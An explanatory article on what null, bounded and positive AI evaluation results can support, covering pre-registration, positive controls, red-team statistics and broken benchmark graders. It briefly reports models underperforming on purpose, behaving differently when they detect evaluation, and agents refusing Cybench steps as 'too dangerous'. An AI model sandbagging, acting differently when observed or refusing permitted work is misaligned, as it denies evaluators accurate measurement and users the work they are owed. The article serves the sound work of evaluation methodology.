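# Claim levels for AI evaluation results: what a null, a bound and a positive finding each support

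## What an evaluation result can show, and the levels of claim

An AI evaluation is a test run to learn something about an AI system, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or how often it goes along with harmful requests. The tester chooses tasks or measurements, runs the system on them and scores the output. Someone then turns the score into a claim about the system in a safety report, a paper's abstract or a briefing for a regulator. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on theories of capability, point out that benchmark scores are inferences about capability, although people often present them as direct measurements. Treating a score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

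Findings are hardest to put into words when the outcome is a null result, meaning that the test did not detect the property it was designed to detect. For example, the model may have failed every attempt, or the difference between two conditions may have been too small to distinguish from noise. Given the same null result, one writer might report that the model cannot do the task, and another that it did not do it in fifty tries, which is a much weaker claim. The claim level of a result is the strength of the statement it supports, on a scale that the tester fixes before the test.

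### Behavioural and mechanistic tests

A behavioural test treats the model as a black box. The tester gives it an input and scores what it does. This works with any system, including those whose developers keep the internals secret. Its weakness is that a model can reach the same answer in several ways. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a puzzle from child psychology. Maxi leaves the room, and while he is away someone moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. The model is asked where Maxi will look for it. A model that answers "blue" may have kept track of what Maxi believes, or it may have met the puzzle, with its answer, in its training data.

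In the broad sense, a mechanistic test reads or changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Anyone who has the model's weights can do either during a run. Researchers usually read activations by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact (such as where Maxi thinks the chocolate is) from the activations alone. They can also change the activations, for example by shifting the encoded belief from blue to green, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Van Duijn and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for tests that change activations and call the evidence from probes "representational", because a model can encode information that it never uses.

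Mechanistic tests require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers mostly run them on small models and narrow tasks. Governments read reports by evaluators who mostly study behaviour. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural assurance in AI governance, the UK AI Security Institute's reports describe a model's observable behaviour under test conditions and do not typically include internal probes that others could reproduce. The paper finds that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, leaves the same gap in its reports on models' deceptive behaviour.

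### Capability, tendency and internal property

Tests also differ in whether they measure a capability, a tendency or an internal property, and a null means something different for each. A capability is what a system can do, and a tendency, or propensity, is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the two in almost those words. For example, a model may be able to write a phishing email but almost never write one unasked. An internal property is a fact about the model's computation, such as whether its activations encode particular information.

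A capability test measures only performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A child can fail the Maxi puzzle because she misunderstood the wording, and a language model can fail it because it cannot produce the answer in the required format, even when it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the others. So a null result may mean that the model lacks the capability, that the elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort testers use to bring out what a model can do) was too weak, or even that the model underperformed on purpose.

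Hard elicitation can spoil a test of a tendency, because a model under pressure to misbehave no longer shows what it does when left alone. A null result means that the behaviour was rare or absent in the situations the tester sampled, but those situations may not resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Methods for measuring tendencies are also less mature than those for capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises most indicators of propensity for merely averaging a bias over many items, and proposes a formal model instead. In that model, each task has a lower and an upper demand on a trait, rather than the single level of difficulty used in a capability test, so a system can do badly by being either too cautious or too bold.

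With an internal property, a behavioural null can be nearly worthless. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, supplies a striking case. Earlier researchers had found a "pain direction" in several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), a pattern in the activations that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and the like. Ferrara added this pattern to the activations while the models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe, reading the activations at the point where the model was about to answer, told pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The pattern also changed what the model did. When Ferrara offered it a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs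 in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, against 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. Anyone who had concluded from the model's silence that nothing was there would have been wrong. (Whether the model feels anything is a separate matter, which the experiment does not touch.)

A null result from a mechanistic experiment also supports only a narrow claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studies whether a model that explains its own answer draws on what actually caused the answer. The paper holds that a failed test supports only the words "not established", because the experimenter tried one intervention, at one place in the network, at one strength, and the information could have travelled by another route.

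### Why successes and failures weigh differently

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound. More fine-tuning, better tools or a new way of prompting might turn the failure into a success. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then put the same model inside a better scaffold, the code and tools that surround a model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

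A success on an evaluation does not settle every question about a capability, though even a failure can settle some. Barnett and Thiergart write that a success "conclusively establishes" the capability, while van Duijn and colleagues write that success on a single test does not establish a capacity. The two statements concern claims of different scope. Once someone has checked the scoring, it is beyond dispute that this model produced this result under these conditions. Further tests are needed to show that it can handle tasks of the same kind in other wordings and settings.

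Failed attempts to provoke harmful output can be good evidence about how often a model produces it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much they show. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in a hundred would get through 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of one in a thousand, the model would get through 59% of the time, so a clean run is only weak evidence against that rate. Kaur gives a null from a fixed set of prompts practically no weight as evidence that no method could draw out the harmful output, however many prompts the tester runs. That seems right, because failures can bound the rate under a given procedure but cannot rule out that an untried procedure would succeed.

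The same confusion arose in medicine decades ago. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" merely because it found no significant difference. In one trial they cite, the investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. They declared the two treatments equally effective, although the data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

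### The levels

Four levels of claim cover nulls and three cover positive findings, which are results that exceed what the controls produce. In each group, every level after the first requires something the previous one did not.

| Level | What the tester may write | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument failure | The test would have missed the property even if it were there | Nothing about the model; an unchecked null supports no more than a statement about the test |
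| Non-detection | Not established under these conditions | A positive control: a case that has the property, and in which the same test finds it |
| Bound | The rate or effect is below a stated number, under these conditions | Enough independent trials to compute a useful limit at a stated confidence |
| Inability or absence | The model cannot do it, or does not have it | A linking assumption: a premise, with reasons, that carries the bound to untested conditions |
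| Detected effect | Something happened beyond the background | A comparison with shams, runs in which the tester changed nothing, or with another baseline |
| Specific effect | The named variable produced it | A matched control: the same intervention without that variable |
| General property | The model has the property beyond this test | Success on new tasks, wordings and settings |

Writers move from a bound to a claim of inability without noticing more often than they take any other such step. More trials do not justify this move, because they tighten the bound only under the tested conditions. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need to try only the methods that an attacker could manage, so a team that outdoes every likely attacker could in principle draw a conclusion from its own failure. They doubt that current evaluations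 come close to meeting this standard.

Claims that an effect is absent need the same restraint. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly, sets a band around zero before the run and reports a "bounded absence" if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. The effect is then smaller than the edge of the band on that instrument and at that sample size, but it may not be zero.

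Many mechanistic studies with positive findings detect an effect without showing that it is specific. A hard enough push on a network's activations will change the output, whatever the push was meant to represent. Eftekharizadeh found an effect clearly larger than that of a random push with matched geometry, and many researchers would have accepted this as proof. But a push built by the same procedure from scrambled labels, and so without the information in question, reproduced most of the effect.

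### Fifty attempts

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 50 independent attempts at breaking into a practice server, and the model succeeds in none. The laboratory then runs the same test on a second model that it already knows can break into such servers. If the second model also scores 0 of 50, the test failed to detect an ability that was present, so the laboratory has learned nothing about the first model. Perhaps the server was down, or the scoring script rejected correct answers.

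If the capable model scores 45 of 50 instead, the test works and the null result becomes informative. A standard calculation for zero counts puts the tested model's success rate below 5.8% under those conditions, at 95% confidence. This is a bound, and it does not show that the model cannot do the task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would still score 0 of 50 about 60% of the time. The bound also does not apply to the same model with better tools or a longer time limit.

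If the tested model instead scores 1 of 50, and someone has checked the record and confirmed that the break-in was real, the result shows that the model can do the task. Its success rate is somewhere between about 0.05% and 10.6%, at 95% confidence. Scores of 0 of 50 and 1 of 50 give similar evidence about the rate, because almost every rate below 5.8% is compatible with both, though 1 of 50 is also compatible with rates up to 10.6%. If the attempts had been chances to deceive a user, one deception would show that the model sometimes deceives in such situations, but it would be weak support for calling the model deceptive.

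Real studies often lack the second model. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a randomised experiment testing whether a written theory's format affects the program a language model builds from it. For one null, the researchers excluded two possible faults in their apparatus, but they state that they ran no positive control and so have not measured the smallest effect it could have detected. The null is therefore not an established non-detection.

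### The lack of a standard

Evaluators have no agreed standard for deciding which level of claim a result supports. Kaur notes the absence of field-level standards, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that existing reports often make it hard to determine what the researchers did and what their findings warrant. Overstatement is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about a whole class, such as "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning", when the study tested a specific model in a specific configuration. A few authors have published their own schemes. The seven levels above are a working scale built from similar distinctions and have no official standing.

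Several of the most relevant works, including those of Kaur, Eftekharizadeh and Ferrara, are single-author preprints from 2026. Readers can check their logic and arithmetic from the text, but the experimental numbers in each come from one researcher's set-up and deserve less weight until other groups repeat the experiments.

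## Fixing in advance which outcome supports which claim

Because there is no agreed standard, evaluators have to decide for themselves which claim each result will support. If they wait until after the run, they already know which rule gives the answer they hoped for, whereas a rule chosen beforehand allows the result to go against them.

Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant and wants to report that it rarely reveals one customer's data to another. The team plans to send 300 independent requests for someone else's data and decides it can tolerate a leak rate of at most 1%. It also builds a deliberately leaky version of the assistant to check that the test catches leaks. Before sending the first request, the team writes down what it will claim for each possible result.

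| Outcome | What the team will write |
|---|---|
| No leaks, but the test also misses those of the leaky version | The test did not work, and we have learned nothing about the assistant |
| No leaks, and the test catches those of the leaky version | The assistant leaks on fewer than 1% of requests like these (95% confidence) |
| 1 to 6 leaks | The assistant can leak, and we cannot say whether its rate is above or below 1% |
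| 7 or more leaks | The assistant leaks on more than 1% of requests like these (95% confidence) |

If the team had set no limit beforehand, it could have picked a round number just above any result and reported that the rate was below it. Three leaks in 300 requests put the rate below 2.6%, so the team could announce a rate "under our limit of 3%". Twenty leaks put the rate below 10%, so it could announce that at least nine requests in ten are safe. Statisticians measure the weight of an outcome by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the property is present divided by its probability if the property is absent. If the team would have written a favourable sentence whether the assistant was leaky or sound, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence either way. The count is still informative, and a reader who learns that there were 20 leaks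 in 300 can apply their own limit.

Writing the table also tests the design. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 requests without a leak only 22% of the time, so an acceptable assistant would usually land in the undecided row. A team that works this out beforehand can plan more requests instead of being tempted to loosen the limit afterwards. Kaur likewise argues for calculating what an evaluation could show "while there is still time to change the design".

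### What to write down

The property needs a definition that includes its scoring. A harm rate does not belong to the model alone, as Kaur points out, because it also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the kind of misuse in question and the way the tester samples prompts. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will give the same model a higher rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how test conditions change measured safety, reports that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent effect or reverse its direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists 29 pre-registered dimensions of the analysis, which gives an idea of how many choices an analyst could otherwise make after seeing the data. (To pre-register a study is to file its hypotheses and analysis plan before running it.)

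The next thing to fix is the configuration. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, defines the object of evaluation as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Without access to the customer database, the customer-service assistant has little to leak, so a clean result from that version supports no claim about the version with access.

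The rules for stopping and restarting are the easiest conditions to forget. If each run of a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad system, a team that runs it five times and reports the best run has a 23% chance of a false pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, addresses this by giving the auditor a fixed error budget in advance. Every confirmatory audit uses part of that budget once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. The protocol also registers the tools, the computing budget, the baseline and the rule for choosing which of the agent's products to score.

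In the same protocol, the auditor names the smallest useful gain over the baseline, and the lower end of the confidence interval must reach it. Suppose the smallest useful gain is 2 points and the agent improves by 3, with an interval from 1 to 5. The improvement is distinguishable from zero, but it fails the check because the interval includes gains too small to be useful. For a claim that a rate is low, the upper end of the interval must not exceed the limit.

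How large an effect matters is a different question from how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives the required strength from the losses caused by two mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is the better choice only if the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*. Since a test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, that ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*). A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a result at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The assistant's 300 clean requests are far too few, because they favour a leak rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of only about 4.5. Kaur calculates that a factor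 of 100 takes 915 clean requests. The method's weak point is *O*, which is usually a guess, but stating it lets readers try another value and check whether the conclusion still holds.

The last step is to write the sentence that each possible outcome would support, including the ambiguous outcomes. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a pre-registered experiment on groups of trading models, defines three verdicts, which the researchers apply mechanically and in order. A "pass" requires the main predictions to hold. A "clean negative" requires a working instrument and a systematic miss larger than a stated level of noise. Every other result is a "cap", and the researchers must then name the check that blocked a pass or a clean negative and say what would unblock it. Without a category like this, ambiguous results end up in whichever of the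 other two the writer prefers.

### Four published schemes

Four authors have published fuller rules. The rules in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) come from an experiment that altered models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Kaur's rules are for red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful output. Srivastava's are for deployment decisions, and Eftekharizadeh's are for research on models' explanations of their own answers.

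| Scheme | Claims it allows | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | From a diagnosis of the instrument, through a bound, to controlled evidence that a model can report changes to its own activations | A bound under the tested conditions, provided the test detects a known positive |
| Kaur | From an upper limit on the harm rate to a hundredfold shift of the odds towards safety | An upper limit in every case, and evidence of safety if there are enough trials for the harm rate in question |
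| Srivastava | Supported within bounds, refuted, unresolved, not applicable | "Supported" if the upper confidence limit is at or below a threshold set before the test, otherwise "unresolved" |
| Eftekharizadeh | "Not established", or a positive finding that has passed its specificity control | "Not established" |

Ferrara first requires two checks of the instrument. One uses a model fine-tuned to report when a run has been altered, and the other uses a probe that looks for a trace of the alteration in the activations. If either check fails, a null result can only be used to diagnose the instrument. If both succeed and the tested model still cannot tell altered runs from shams, the result bounds its ability to detect alterations for that model, that strength of alteration and that way of asking. The higher claim levels are for positive results. If the model notices an alteration but cannot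 say what was removed, the result supports only the claim that it is sensitive to disturbance. If it notices only the alterations that also damage its answers, Ferrara attributes the result to the damage.

Ferrara gives mixed results the lowest level whose conditions are all met, whereas Kaur tells laboratories to report the highest row that their design supports. The two instructions suit different kinds of scale. Kaur's rows mostly require increasing numbers of the same sort of trial, so a design that supports a strong claim also supports the weaker ones, and reporting only the weakest would lose information. Ferrara's levels include rival explanations of the same data, so choosing the highest would mean choosing the most flattering explanation. An evaluator who borrows either scheme needs to know which kind of scale it uses.

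Writing rules down does not ensure that a paper follows them. Ferrara's rules forbid concluding from a null that a model lacks all introspective access, yet Ferrara claims in the abstract to show "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect". The tests covered eight models of up to about 15 billion parameters and one class of internal change. The introduction states these limits, but many readers will see only the abstract. The appendix that contains the rules also mentions events from the run, such as one family of questions producing no scorable answers, so readers cannot tell from its text alone which rules were written before the run.

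Srivastava separates three records that reports often merge: the test result, the status of each claim, and the decision to deploy. The result consists of counts, intervals and traces. The status is one of four:

- "Supported (bounded)" applies only to the stated population, versions, time window and conditions. For a rate, it requires a threshold set before the test and an upper confidence limit no higher than that threshold.
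- "Refuted" means that admissible evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
- "Unresolved" means that some crucial evidence is missing or too weak, whether in coverage, validity, independence or precision.
- "Not applicable" needs a written justification that someone else can review.

A claim also goes back to "unresolved" if the developer updates the model and the evidence for the claim depends critically on the old version. It stays unresolved until someone produces new evidence.

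The scheme's strength is its rule for "unresolved" claims. A developer may not fully deploy a system while a claim that bears on a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, so a weak test cannot count as evidence of safety. Restricted operation is allowed only if a control outside the model, with evidence that it works, keeps the harm from reaching people. However, "unresolved" is a coarse category that covers a broken test, a working test with too few trials, and a good test by a team with a stake in the answer, each of which needs a different remedy. A report that uses the four statuses should also state why a claim is unresolved. Srivastava presents the framework as a specification not yet validated empirically, and adds that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

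Eftekharizadeh treats positive and negative results by different standards. A positive result must beat its matched control, which the paper calls a specificity control. The edits to the activations must also be of comparable size, and the contrast must isolate the variable that the claim names. A negative result supports only "not established". To protect both kinds of result, the paper splits its items into three sets. The researcher develops a method on the first, settles the remaining choices on the second, and analyses the third once. The researcher may not replace a method that fails on the third set, because trying methods until one succeeds is a search, and success found that way is weak evidence.

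### Whether a clean result is evidence of safety

The schemes differ most on this point. In the assistant example, there were no leaks in 300 requests and the control worked. Under Srivastava's scheme, the claim that the assistant leaks on at most 1% of such requests is "supported". Kaur would count the result as positive evidence of safety, and at harm rates this high would even give a clean run more evidential weight than a single observed failure. Ferrara's rules, extended to this case, give a bound, with a warning against reading it as inability. Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, one can say only that leaking is "not established".

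Comparing the claims resolves much of the conflict. Kaur and Srivastava ask how often something happens under a given procedure, which repeated trials of that procedure can estimate. Eftekharizadeh asks whether a causal route exists anywhere in a network, so a hundred trials at one place leave the other routes untested. Eftekharizadeh still allows bounds, in the form of claims that an effect is negligibly small, on the one measurement fine enough to support them.

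A clean result can be positive evidence of safety when the claim is about a rate, the threshold was fixed in advance and there were enough trials. Refusing to say so would waste information, and a laboratory that gets "not established" however many trials it runs has little reason to run more. But in Kaur's ladder, "safe" means only that the harm rate is half that of the unsafe hypothesis. Evidence that an assistant leaks on 0.5% of requests instead of 1% favours safety in that sense, though a bank might find 0.5% far too high.

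The disagreement hardly matters for rare harms, because a short test run with no failures is weak evidence under every scheme. Kaur advises a laboratory testing for such harms to state that null results cannot certify the category at any feasible test size, and to name the other evidence it relies on. Srivastava leaves the claim unresolved and, if the harm is grave enough, withholds permission to deploy. The two rules work well together, since a developer can follow Kaur's when reporting the result and Srivastava's when deciding whether to deploy.

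### Score ranges in model reports

Dangerous-capability tests often produce a score instead of a count of failures, and a score needs its own rule for which claim it supports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers publish test results alongside a new model. It has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, developers must state whether a model's score on a test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, they must give the score ranges that would indicate presence or absence, justify those ranges, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after the run. If a test plays no important part in the safety assessment, developers may state that instead.

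The standard gives an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence against expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that cannot match the undergraduates is unlikely to have the more demanding skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the skill is present and leads to further tests. Because the test is easy, failing it is more informative than passing it, whereas successes usually establish more than failures do.

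The example doesn't address the quality of elicitation, but a low score rules out the skill only if the elicitation was good. STREAM has separate criteria for describing elicitation, and a reader has to apply them before trusting the range. The example also doesn't cover a score of 57% with a confidence interval from 52% to 62%. Under Srivastava's rule, the claim would stay unresolved because the upper end of the interval lies above the line. A developer who adopts score ranges should state in the same sentence whether they apply to the score or to the end of its interval.

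Another criterion applies the same idea to the report's overall conclusion. The developer must say what evidence would have changed that conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the criterion's example, the developer gives two government institutes a list of five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk tier. One condition is that access to the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

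STREAM covers reporting, not test quality, so it requires developers to disclose when they set the ranges, while McCaslin and colleagues only recommend setting them in advance. A report that discloses ranges chosen afterwards can still earn full credit on this criterion. That limit is sensible for a reporting standard, but it means a high STREAM grade does not show that the developer set its ranges before it had its scores.

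### Showing that the rules came first

Readers can seldom check that the rules were written before the results came in. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The easiest remedy is a public, time-stamped copy of the rules. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether models' internal signals reveal that a question is underspecified, has a table showing when the researchers committed each rule to their code repository and when the first result came in. They concede that this "establishes order, not independence", since they control the repository. Some runs began within minutes of the rule because the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written. Such a record cannot rule out an earlier, unlogged run, which is why a third party's copy is stronger evidence.

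Rules fixed in advance may still change, for example if a provider withdraws a setting or the plan turns out to contradict itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way of reporting evaluations in which evaluators state in advance which deviations they will allow, and document the performance they expect. The log of the experiment with trading models lists three amendments. Two preceded all the runs they governed. The third followed faults that the researchers' checks had caught, and it is logged as blind only to the re-run, so it offers weaker protection than the other two. Rules that researchers write together with their results can still be useful for exploring data, as long as nobody presents them as having been written earlier.

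A rule may be hardest to keep when it produces a positive result that the researcher distrusts. After three models had failed the specificity control, Eftekharizadeh tested a fourth, and it passed on one measurement. An audit then showed that the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the pass. Tightening the criterion then would have removed the positive result. The paper instead keeps the original criterion, reports the pass, and gives the reasons for doubting it.

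## Checking that the test could have detected the property

Evaluators can find out whether a null comes from the model or from a broken test by working through five checks:

1. Did the model produce answers that the scorer could read?
2. Did the tools and the environment work?
3. Does the grader accept correct solutions?
4. Does a positive control pass the same test?
5. Are enough of the tasks within a capable model's reach?

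The order of the checks matters because a fault that an early check would catch also affects the later ones. If the grader rejects correct answers, a capable reference model will fail too, and its failure won't identify the grader as the cause. The earlier checks are needed even if the reference model passes, because the tested model may have run into a problem that the reference model avoided, such as an unusual answer format.

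These checks depend on good records. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives official advice on keeping them. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The document recommends that outside evaluators who run automated tests on language models start with small runs on part of the data and keep full logs, including those of any model that acts as a judge. Each log should record the model version, provider, code version and settings. Evaluators should then read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and sort the failures into categories to reveal patterns across runs. Interpreting results is outside the document's scope, so it doesn't cover what evaluators can claim after finding a fault.

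### Scorable answers

Scoring scripts often count blank answers, answers cut off at the length limit, correct answers in the wrong format and refusals all as failures. The sign of this in the logs is a high share of outputs from which the script extracted nothing. Ferrara excluded one model because only 5 of its 384 answers were scorable. An evaluator who kept the outputs can fix format errors by correcting the script and scoring the outputs again. Truncated answers require a new run with a higher limit.

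Refusals are harder to spot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped making progress halfway through. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

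A refusal is a valid result in a test of a tendency, but it is an instrument failure in a test of a capability because it doesn't show whether the model can do the task. In a capability test, the evaluator should either repeat the run on a version of the model without the safeguards or count refusals separately from failed attempts.

### Tools and environment

When an agent uses tools, its log may contain messages such as "command not found", "module not found" or "permission denied", along with timeouts and truncated tool output. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, report that errors in tool use account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. In one case they cite, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

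Some tool errors, though, are the agent's own mistakes, such as a malformed command, and these are part of the result. To distinguish them from faults in the environment, the evaluator can run a correct version of the command by hand in the same environment. If that also fails, the environment needs repair, and the evaluator should rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison. Since nobody can read every transcript, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling those in which the agent hit a limit or a tool error, and those from models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

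The evaluator's copy of the model can also be faulty. A provider may serve it with coarsely rounded weights, or the evaluator may have wrapped its input in the wrong template. The International Network warns that such degradation is difficult to detect from aggregate results, and advises comparing a small set of results with published scores and investigating any large gap. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* first checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

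### Graders that reject correct solutions

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that, with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials usually indicates a broken task rather than an incapable agent. This is a sensible rule for everyday coding tasks. But designers of dangerous-capability tests choose tasks that current models may really be unable to do, so a 0% pass rate on those tests is only a reason to inspect the task.

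OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how many false failures a grader can create. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of tests that it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description did not mention. One problem asked for a change to a diagram tool, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so many valid solutions failed with an import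 error. An evaluator who sees an error like that in a log, before the tests have checked any behaviour, should suspect the grader.

The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so neither percentage is the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure is relevant for interpreting failures on the audited problems. When a strong model repeatedly fails one of them, the problem is more likely than not to be flawed.

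OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these tasks are broken because their tests are so thin that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, which leaves 23% to 25% of tasks that could fail correct solutions. Models must still pass some of those tasks, since frontier models have reached a pass rate of 80.3%.

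The usual safeguard is to run a reference solution, a known correct answer, through the grader. Anthropic recommends this as proof that the task is solvable and that the grader is correctly configured. The SWE-bench audits suggest that it doesn't prove the grader is correctly configured. The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the same code change as the reference solution, so that solution passes them, while other correct solutions fail. A better check is to write two or three solutions that reach the goal by different methods and confirm that the grader accepts them all.

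Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a written policy. They looked first at tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, and at tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults: nine had expected actions that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solves on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty half, which therefore measured almost nothing.

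Language models can help find such faults. Two models that Kirgis and colleagues used as judges caught over 90% of the faulty tasks, but a quarter to a third of the tasks they flagged were sound, so a person has to make the final decision. The evaluator also needs to inspect successful runs, because a review that covers only failures will find only the errors that lower the score, and correcting those alone will make the model look better than it is.

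### Choosing a positive control

Reading logs finds faults that leave a trace. A positive control can also expose faults that leave none, because it runs a subject that has the property through the whole test. The subject may be another model with an established record on similar tasks, a version of the tested model fine-tuned to have the property (like the deliberately leaky assistant), or a skilled person.

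The evidence that the control has the property must come from outside the test. The control should also get the same prompts, tools, limits and grader as the tested model, since a control that passes with a better set-up shows only that the test works with that set-up. It should be only about as capable as the claim requires, because a test that an expert hacker passes easily may still fail to detect a competent hacker's ability.

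When no suitable control exists, the evaluator can give the tested model the solution and check whether the model can carry it out and get credit. This checks everything from the model's answer to its score, but not whether the set-up gives the model a fair chance of finding the solution.

The main weakness of a positive control is that the reference model may be easier to elicit than the target. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives an example. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In the team's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. An evaluator who used Opus 4.1 as the control would have concluded that the test worked and that Opus 4.5 was somewhat weaker. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding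 agent, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than in the standard scaffold.

The team also corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible, which brought Opus 4.5's score to 95%. They had designed the grading when the best agents scored around 20%, and Opus 4.5 often reached correct answers by methods they had not anticipated. A control can therefore pass even when the same grader rejects the tested model's correct work.

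Kaur notes that a control can also mislead if the tested model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated. The control's success rate then overstates the test's power, and the null is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. A control fine-tuned to show the property may overstate the power especially, because it doesn't hide the property. Using two controls from different model families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and weak elicitation of the target model can still limit what a working test shows.

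### A control that seldom succeeds

A control that succeeds only occasionally shows that the test can detect the ability but may still miss it. Suppose the known-capable model breaks into the practice server in only 2% of its attempts. An equally capable model would fail 50 times in a row with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the tested model's 50 failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the same ability.

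| Control's success rate | Chance that an equally capable model fails all 50 attempts | Attempts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

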